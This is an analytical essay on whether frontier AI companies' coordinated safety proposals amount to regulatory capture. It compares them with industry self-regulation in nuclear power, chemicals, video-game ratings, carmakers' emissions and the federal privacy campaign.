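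The European case comes closer to the standard because the documents show OpenAI asking for something like what it later got. But Google, Microsoft and several governments also wanted lighter rules, so OpenAI's share of the influence is unclear. The rules also became much stricter after 2021, since the Commission's first draft that year had no specific duties for general-purpose models and the final Act has many. The lighter approach may also have been right, because the danger of a general-purpose model depends partly on how people use it. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, gives this possibility as one reason why a match between a policy and an industry's wishes does not prove capture.

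The White House accord of September 2026 may be another case of corrosive capture. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives reports under the accord or can impose penalties, which suits the companies. But the accord would count as corrosive capture only if it displaced something stronger. The stalled executive order for a new regulator may have been stronger, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised the president against that regulator. A record of why the administration dropped the order would be the most useful evidence.

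Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases. In AI it may miss many, since most evidence of intent is in companies' internal messages. The *Buist* lawsuit could reveal some of them if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them. Until then, the lack of proof is only weak evidence that the companies are innocent.

The remedy also depends on how bad the capture is. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule, or with an entirely new one, and weak if the rule still does more good than harm. Critics such as Miller move quickly from suspecting a company's motives to opposing the rules it supports, but that only follows if the capture is strong. If companies have weakened a law that is still useful, repealing it would give them more of what they wanted.

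### Why agreement between rivals raises suspicion

Competitors may all support the same safety rule because they know something about the danger that outsiders do not, or because they expect to profit from the rule. An observer who sees only the endorsement has trouble telling these reasons apart.

Suppose an observer thinks a proposed rule is 50% likely to serve the public. Each of three companies would support a good rule 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If they decide separately and all support it, the probability that the rule is good rises to 89%. If they settle on one position together, their three endorsements carry no more information than one, and the probability rises only to 67%. If the rule would make all three richer whether or not it made anyone safer, they would support it either way, and the observer should stay at 50%.

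Coordination can therefore make companies' support less informative, and it may also make that support more effective. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study considered industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. There is good reason to be suspicious of a negotiated position, since officials who treat it as three separate expert opinions will give it too much weight.

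The charge of regulatory capture fits the events of summer 2026 to some extent. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for outside testing, and Axios observed that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The plans differed on who should have the final say, which suggests that the three had not simply agreed on a text. Their companies then held private talks about a standards body, and AI developers asked for an antitrust exemption, a request that a Trump administration official dismissed as "moat-digging".

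Critics with very different politics drew the same conclusion. Hanley and Rao, writing in the left-leaning Washington Monthly, thought the request for an exemption was a pretext. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on the conservative site The Patriot Post, accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". Agreement between such different critics is some evidence that they are right, just as agreement between rival companies is. But a company that sincerely feared an accident might have made the same request.

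Support for a rule is more convincing when it comes from a company that expects to lose by it. Meta's endorsement of tests that might stop it from publishing a model would be strong evidence, as would Anthropic's endorsement of an exemption that helped open-weight competitors. The three founders of the standards body could make their agreement easier to judge by publishing what each wanted before the talks began. Outsiders could then see which clauses all three had proposed separately and which appeared only after they met.

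## What happened when other industries coordinated

Joint action by AI developers is too recent for anyone to have measured much of its effect. Other industries have tried most of the same arrangements, and in some cases researchers or officials later checked what had changed. The six American cases here are three industries that set rules for themselves, a research pact that the government attacked as a way to delay progress, a deal that split an industry, and a long campaign for a federal law.

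### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of that year, American nuclear operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged to it ever since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) counted 27 members, and there were 22 by the time of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

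Inspection teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) include engineers on loan from other operators, more than 600 of them in 2006. The teams compare a plant with standards that the industry wrote to go beyond federal rules, give it a score and later check whether the operator has fixed the faults. Members' dues paid for most of INPO's $81.6 million budget in 2007. Its board consists almost entirely of utility executives, so the companies oversee their own inspector.

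If a plant does badly and its owner does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the owner's chief executive and then to the owner's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though it had never done so by 2007. A suspended company would find it hard to get insurance, because most operators share an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reads INPO's reports. A bad score alone can raise a member's premiums.

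The NRC backs this system with its power to close a plant. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors. But King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The paper also summarises the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Rees thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He gave much of the credit to the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and noted that there were few operators and that regulation limited competition between them.

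Another explanation is that the operators were financially responsible for one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to pay deferred premiums. At the time of *Senate Hearing 107-666*, these premiums made up most of the roughly $9 billion available for each accident. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that it drove the companies to create INPO. The arrangement may help explain why they have kept INPO strong, but it is less convincing as the reason they founded it, because in 1979 the law capped the deferred premium at $5 million per reactor. The companies probably had more to fear from new regulation and public hostility.

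According to INPO, the typical nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and it shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant was producing more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier rates. Output has since passed 93%, although shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

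These before-and-after figures come from INPO, which has an interest in claiming credit, and there is no control group because every operator joined. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that electricity deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners, neither of which had much to do with INPO, raised operating performance by about 10%. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody can say by how much.

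The operators also had an unusually good commercial reason to cooperate. A plant that runs at 91% of capacity instead of 63% sells 44% more electricity, and many of the habits that prevent accidents also prevent breakdowns. Utilities could teach each other these habits without losing customers, since most had regional monopolies in 1979. INPO says that members kept sharing safety information after some began to compete, which is mildly encouraging for industries whose companies are rivals from the start.

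### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, and the Bhopal disaster had convinced the larger companies that they could not repair their reputations separately. In 1989 their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

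The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no targets. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that it could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

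Only some chemical companies joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for nuclear operators. King and Lenox used the government's public register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

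Companies that were large, well known or dirtier than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members did not improve any faster than non-members. In some of the models they improved more slowly, though that result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress even though the programme had apparently contributed nothing to it.

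King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A dirty company could join to hide among cleaner ones, and any member could adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. They also pointed out that overfishing leaves fishermen without fish, while a chemical company's pollution hurts its fellow members only if the public notices. A trade association can therefore help its members by improving the industry's public image, even if their plants pollute as much as before.

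Consistent with this, Barnett and King found that accidents stopped lowering rivals' share prices once the programme began. Investors seem to have been reassured, but the emissions data give little evidence that they should have been, at least about pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct a weakness in the earlier study. If companies with stubborn pollution problems are the ones that join, members will compare badly with non-members even if the programme helps them. So they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for Dow. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, because membership covers the whole company, although nothing in Louisiana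 has changed. Plants like the one in Louisiana give a fairer test of what membership does.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That is equivalent to about four years of reductions at the average plant, which was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The method assumes that a company's plants are not linked in some other way, such as a shared preference for old equipment. An earlier draft of the paper found smaller increases, and only in some versions of the model. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by 15.9%.

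The results for accidents were better than those for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. The estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so neither deserves much confidence, but both are reductions. The most likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion injures a company's own staff, stops its production and gets into the news, so the company has plenty of reason to take good advice about explosions, even from an association that cannot punish it.

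The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that early joiners got most of the benefit or the rest of the industry caught up.

#### Adding outside certification

By then the programme had changed. Campaigners had tested it in 1992 by telephoning 192 member plants and asking nine questions about policies the plants had promised to make public. Of the 58% that responded, only 17% answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but in a repeat of the test in 1998, only a quarter of plants could and would give the information. In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by outside auditors, to start in 2005 and be renewed every three years. When a student newspaper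 asked about the research that year, the industry cited its new management system and outside checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

Third-party certification was roughly what the critics had asked for, but two studies found that it made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

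A null result can mean that the data were too noisy to reveal a modest benefit. But it is also to be expected, because the auditors certified that a company had the required management system, not that it had reached any particular level of emissions. Even an honest and independent auditor can certify a company that has set itself an easy target and met it.

### Video-game ratings

On 9 December 1993, more than 100 makers and sellers of video games promised to develop a common rating system. A few hours later, the two largest producers, Nintendo and Sega, attacked each other at a Senate hearing. Nintendo's representative said that *Night Trap*, a vampire game released by Sega, would never appear on a Nintendo system, and Sega's representative replied that such games were for adults. *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games* (Walsh, 1993) reported that the industry's united front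 had "evaporated" within the day. Senator Herbert Kohl told the companies, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will," according to *Video Game Executives Aren’t Kidding Around With Ratings System* (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

Two months later, Kohl and two other senators introduced a bill to make good on this. The U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (1994) would have created a federal commission and given it a year to work with the industry on voluntary ratings. The commission would close down if it found the ratings adequate, but could otherwise write binding rules. This was a neat design because the companies could get rid of the regulator by doing the job well. The bill also contained an antitrust exemption, but only for developing and publishing the guidelines, and it did not cover boycotts.

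The video game companies' trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators' votes* reports that by July, the senators who had threatened to regulate the industry were praising the rating plan. Congress never needed to pass a law.

The board can punish a publisher that hides content from it. According to ESRB's *Our History*, it set up a system of fines and other sanctions in 2000 and raised the maximum fine to $1 million in 2006. Its strongest sanction is to suspend a publisher's access to ratings, because shops usually will not stock an unrated game (Engadget's *ESRB*, 2006). This sanction therefore relies on a small number of large retailers. The board told GamesIndustry.biz (*Loot box disclosure fines are a joke*) that it had issued fines but could not discuss them publicly, so how often it does so is unknown.

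There is good public evidence on what happened in shops because, from 2000, the FTC sent children aged 13 to 16 in alone to try to buy games rated M (suitable for ages 17 and over).

| Survey year | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Six years after the video game industry created its ratings, when the senators had long been satisfied, a child could still buy almost any game. The senators' original threat had led to labels but little enforcement in stores.

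Most of the improvement came between 2003 and 2008. In 2005 the discovery of a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* brought new bills in Congress and the states, and in 2006 the board and the big retailers formed a council whose members promised to enforce the ratings. The FTC published its results throughout and eventually named the shops. In 2009 it reported that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44% of its young shoppers, while GameStop and Target had turned away about nine in ten. Nobody has separated the effects of these pressures.

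A comparison within one retail chain suggests that the games industry's own programme made a difference. In the 2012 survey, the FTC found that Target refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts but sold R-rated films, also restricted for under-17s, to 51% of the children. Across all retailers that year, children could buy R-rated DVDs in 30% of attempts and music with a warning label in 47%.

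The improvement also did not depend on a continuing threat of legislation, at least in the short run. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, which made similar state laws much less likely. A year later the rate was still 13%.

Complying cost little, though. A shop that turned away a 14-year-old lost one sale, and the parent might buy the game anyway. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who warned against a "fig leaf" in 1993, had really wanted publishers to make their games less violent, but they did not have to. The surveys also measured sales in shops, and much of the market has since moved online.

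### Carmakers and smog controls

In the 1950s the American carmakers agreed to work together on reducing exhaust pollution. They pooled their research through their trade association and, under a 1955 agreement, shared the resulting patents without royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association along with General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had used the arrangement since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls and to delay installing them.

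Carmakers had reasons to go along with the alleged scheme. A company that developed a good device would have had to pay to fit it, and customers would not have paid much extra for cleaner air that everybody breathed. Once one company had shown that a device worked, regulators could demand it from all of them, but until then they had no working example to cite. The patent agreement also removed the reward for developing one first.

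California's experience gives the charge some support. Its law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices, all from independent manufacturers, so the carmakers would have to fit other companies' equipment to their 1966 models. Within about two months, the carmakers announced that they could have their own controls ready for 1966.

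The companies denied that they had conspired, and no court decided whether they had. They settled in the autumn of 1969, accepting a decree that restricted their joint research and joint statements to regulators on pollution controls. The year gained in California is the closest thing to a measured effect, and it comes from a single episode.

A European case is better established. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, and all three companies admitted taking part. Their engineers had been meeting, as engineers normally do, to discuss the technical development of the cleaning systems.

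### The four carmakers that sided with California

Fifty years after the smog suit, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers for agreeing to cut emissions. The Trump administration was planning to weaken the federal limits on cars' greenhouse-gas emissions and to end California's power to set its own. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut emissions from new cars by about 3.7% a year through the 2026 models. The existing federal rules would have required cuts of nearly 5% a year. The administration had proposed freezing the limits, and its final rule in 2020 required cuts of 1.5% a year.

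In return, California agreed to treat the four companies' cars as meeting its own rules if they met the terms of the deal, an assurance their rivals did not get. The four could then plan one national fleet regardless of who won in court. This was valuable because California and the other states that followed its standards together bought about a third of new cars.

The department opened its antitrust inquiry within weeks to find out whether the four had agreed with one another, rather than each separately with California. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. John Elias, a career official in the antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's political leadership had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter.

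The rest of the industry split. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the administration's side in the lawsuit over California's powers in October 2019. Volvo joined the California group, and in August 2020 all five companies signed binding agreements with the state. General Motors changed sides in November 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor followed early in 2021.

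Despite pressure from a hostile administration, a minority of companies held to a stricter standard that their larger competitors were free to ignore. It is harder to say how much pollution this prevented, because a stricter federal rule took over from the 2023 models and left the deal little time to work on its own. The timing of the switches also suggests that the other companies were responding more to the law they expected than to their rivals' example.

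### The campaign for a federal privacy law

California passed a broad consumer-privacy law in June 2018. That September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, called for a national privacy law that would override state ones. A year later, 51 chief executives, including those of Amazon and IBM, signed a letter to Congress asking for the same thing. The companies only had to lobby for a law that nearly all of them wanted, and they had enormous sums to spend on it. They didn't have to agree to restrain themselves or monitor one another.

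By the end of 2025, companies still did not have a federal privacy law that overrode state laws. The closest they came was in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bill 53 to 2. It would have overridden most state privacy laws while giving people a limited right to sue companies. California's leaders objected that it would weaken their law, and Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker of the House and a Californian, did not bring it to a vote. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the right to sue. Two years later, the same committee cancelled a vote on another bill at the last minute.

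Meanwhile nineteen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, or twenty counting Florida's, which covers only very large companies. This was the patchwork the companies had warned about, but they adapted to it rather well. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's privacy law. That law is weaker than California's and gives individuals no right to sue, and many later state laws resemble it.

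Olson's theory explains why a few rich companies would pay for a campaign like this, but it is less useful for predicting whether they will win. States with the strongest laws lose something when a federal law overrides them, and their representatives have votes in Congress. Supporters of preemption also disagreed about what should replace the state laws, and that disagreement came into the open each time somebody wrote a bill.

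### The conditions compared

The table sets the six cases beside the American frontier developers.

| Case | Number of firms | Can outsiders see a breach? | Outside sanction | Does one firm's accident hurt the others? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear operators | Dozens at first, 22 now | Inspectors, the insurer and the NRC can; the public mostly cannot | Plant closure; loss of insurance | Yes, severely | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
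| Chemical makers | 130 to 160 in the main study | Emissions yes, from a public register; compliance with the codes hardly | None in the programme | Yes, after Bhopal | No cut in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents early on |
| Video games | More than 100, but few big retailers | Yes, by trying to buy a game | Retailers refuse unrated games; threat of a law | Some, through scandals | Sales to children down from 85% to 13% |
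| Smog research | 4 | No, until outsiders built rival devices | Antitrust suit | Little | Alleged delay |
| California deal | 4, later 5 | Yes, through emissions tests | Binding agreements with the state | Little | The deal held; small separate effect |
| Privacy campaign | Dozens | Nothing to breach | None needed | Some, through scandals | No federal law by the end of 2025 |
| Frontier AI | 6 leading American developers | Partly for released models, hardly for internal ones | Small state fines; improvised federal orders | Probably | Too early to say |

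The two clearest improvements, in nuclear power and video games, came where somebody outside the industry could hurt a company that misbehaved and a checker with no stake in that company examined what it did. Chemical makers had neither at first. When they added outside certification, it covered procedures more than results, and little changed. Andrew King takes a similar view. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he lists three marks of effective programmes: outside pressure, impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can change the rules as circumstances change.

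Having few firms is a less clear advantage. A small group can coordinate more easily, but it can also agree to do less. The smog case involved the fewest companies of any self-organised effort here and has the worst alleged outcome.

Shared harm seems to explain why industries start these programmes better than it explains whether they work. Nuclear and chemical companies both feared the next accident at another company's plant, but only the nuclear operators gave their inspectors any power.

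In every success the companies gave up little, and this condition, which is not in the table, may matter more than those that are. Reliable reactors make more money, shops lose little revenue when they stop selling to 14-year-olds, and chemical plants are cheaper to run without explosions. None of the six cases shows rivals jointly giving up a large profit for safety over a long period. The California deal comes closest, but the companies received a useful guarantee in exchange.

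Six cases are too few to show how often coordination succeeds, and these were not chosen at random. Each was included because it tests a particular condition and because somebody documented it. Many other industry codes have presumably failed without prompting a study or a lawsuit. There are also about as many possible explanations as there are cases. Nuclear power, for example, had a strong regulator, shared liability, little competition and profitable safety measures all at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which of them an industry could do without.

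### Where frontier AI fits

**Nuclear power** is probably the industry that AI executives would most like theirs to resemble. There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, and a disaster at one developer would damage the rest. But no federal agency both inspects frontier models under published rules and has the power to order a dangerous one off the market. The June order against Anthropic showed that officials can do something similar when they choose to, but a company cannot avoid an improvised sanction by meeting a known standard. AI developers also compete directly for customers, and a month of safety testing does not help sell a model the way good maintenance helps a reactor produce more electricity.

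One thing AI developers lack is shared liability, which Congress could create. Suppose a law on the Price-Anderson model made each of six developers pay up to $1 billion towards a disaster at any of the others, and each had a 1% chance of a disaster in a given year. Each company would then expect to pay about $50 million a year for its rivals' accidents. If a joint inspectorate halved the risk, the six would together save $150 million a year on these payments alone, nearly twice what INPO cost in 2007. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones, which is one reason such insurance would be hard to price.

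**Responsible Care** is the closest match to what AI companies do now, and the least flattering. Developers choose their own thresholds, as chemical companies chose their own targets. The audits that Illinois will require and Google has proposed are much like those that chemical makers had from 2005, which brought no visible benefit. The state AI laws do add small fines and, in Illinois, published audit reports. But AI companies' claims are much harder to check. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims because federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions of each chemical. No comparable register exists for AI models, so researchers would lack the data to repeat the study on frontier developers.

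Some of AI's problems resemble those that video-game ratings addressed. Anyone can test whether a public chatbot will help with a dangerous request, just as the FTC could send a teenager into a shop. A federal office could run the same undercover tests on every developer's public models each year and publish the results by company. This would cost little and would not need the companies' permission, but it would not cover unreleased models. Most developers also sell directly to their customers, so there is usually no retailer that can refuse to stock an unrated model.

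The smog case suggests that joint safety research carries risks, and that joint statements about what is technically possible carry greater ones. If the leading AI developers all told a legislature that a safeguard would not be ready for three years, legislators would have trouble contradicting them. In California, independent manufacturers contradicted the carmakers. Outside evaluators and academic researchers might do the same in AI, provided they have enough access and computing power. There is no public sign so far that AI developers have agreed to hold back a safety technique, and they have some reason not to, because business customers want models that are hard to manipulate. They have also published a good deal of their safety research, which the carmakers' arrangement did nothing to encourage.

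The **California deal** suggests how willing companies could go further than their competitors without signing anything with one another. Each developer could make its own binding agreement with a state to meet a stricter testing standard, though the precedent shows that antitrust officials may investigate anyway. States lack a similar incentive to offer AI developers. California could offer carmakers relief from having to meet two different standards, but the state AI laws already resemble one another, and none of them keeps a model off the market. Emissions per mile are also much easier to measure than the danger of a model.

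On preemption, AI developers are repeating the privacy campaign. Their public disagreement about how strong the federal law should be makes their task harder than it was for privacy, but an AI disaster could push Congress to act quickly, which no privacy scandal did. Without such a disaster, the privacy record suggests that companies will have to follow state laws for years and that states will copy whichever bill is easiest to pass. Chris Lehane's plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws therefore looks realistic. That plan also makes the wording of the next few state bills more important than most of the argument in Washington.
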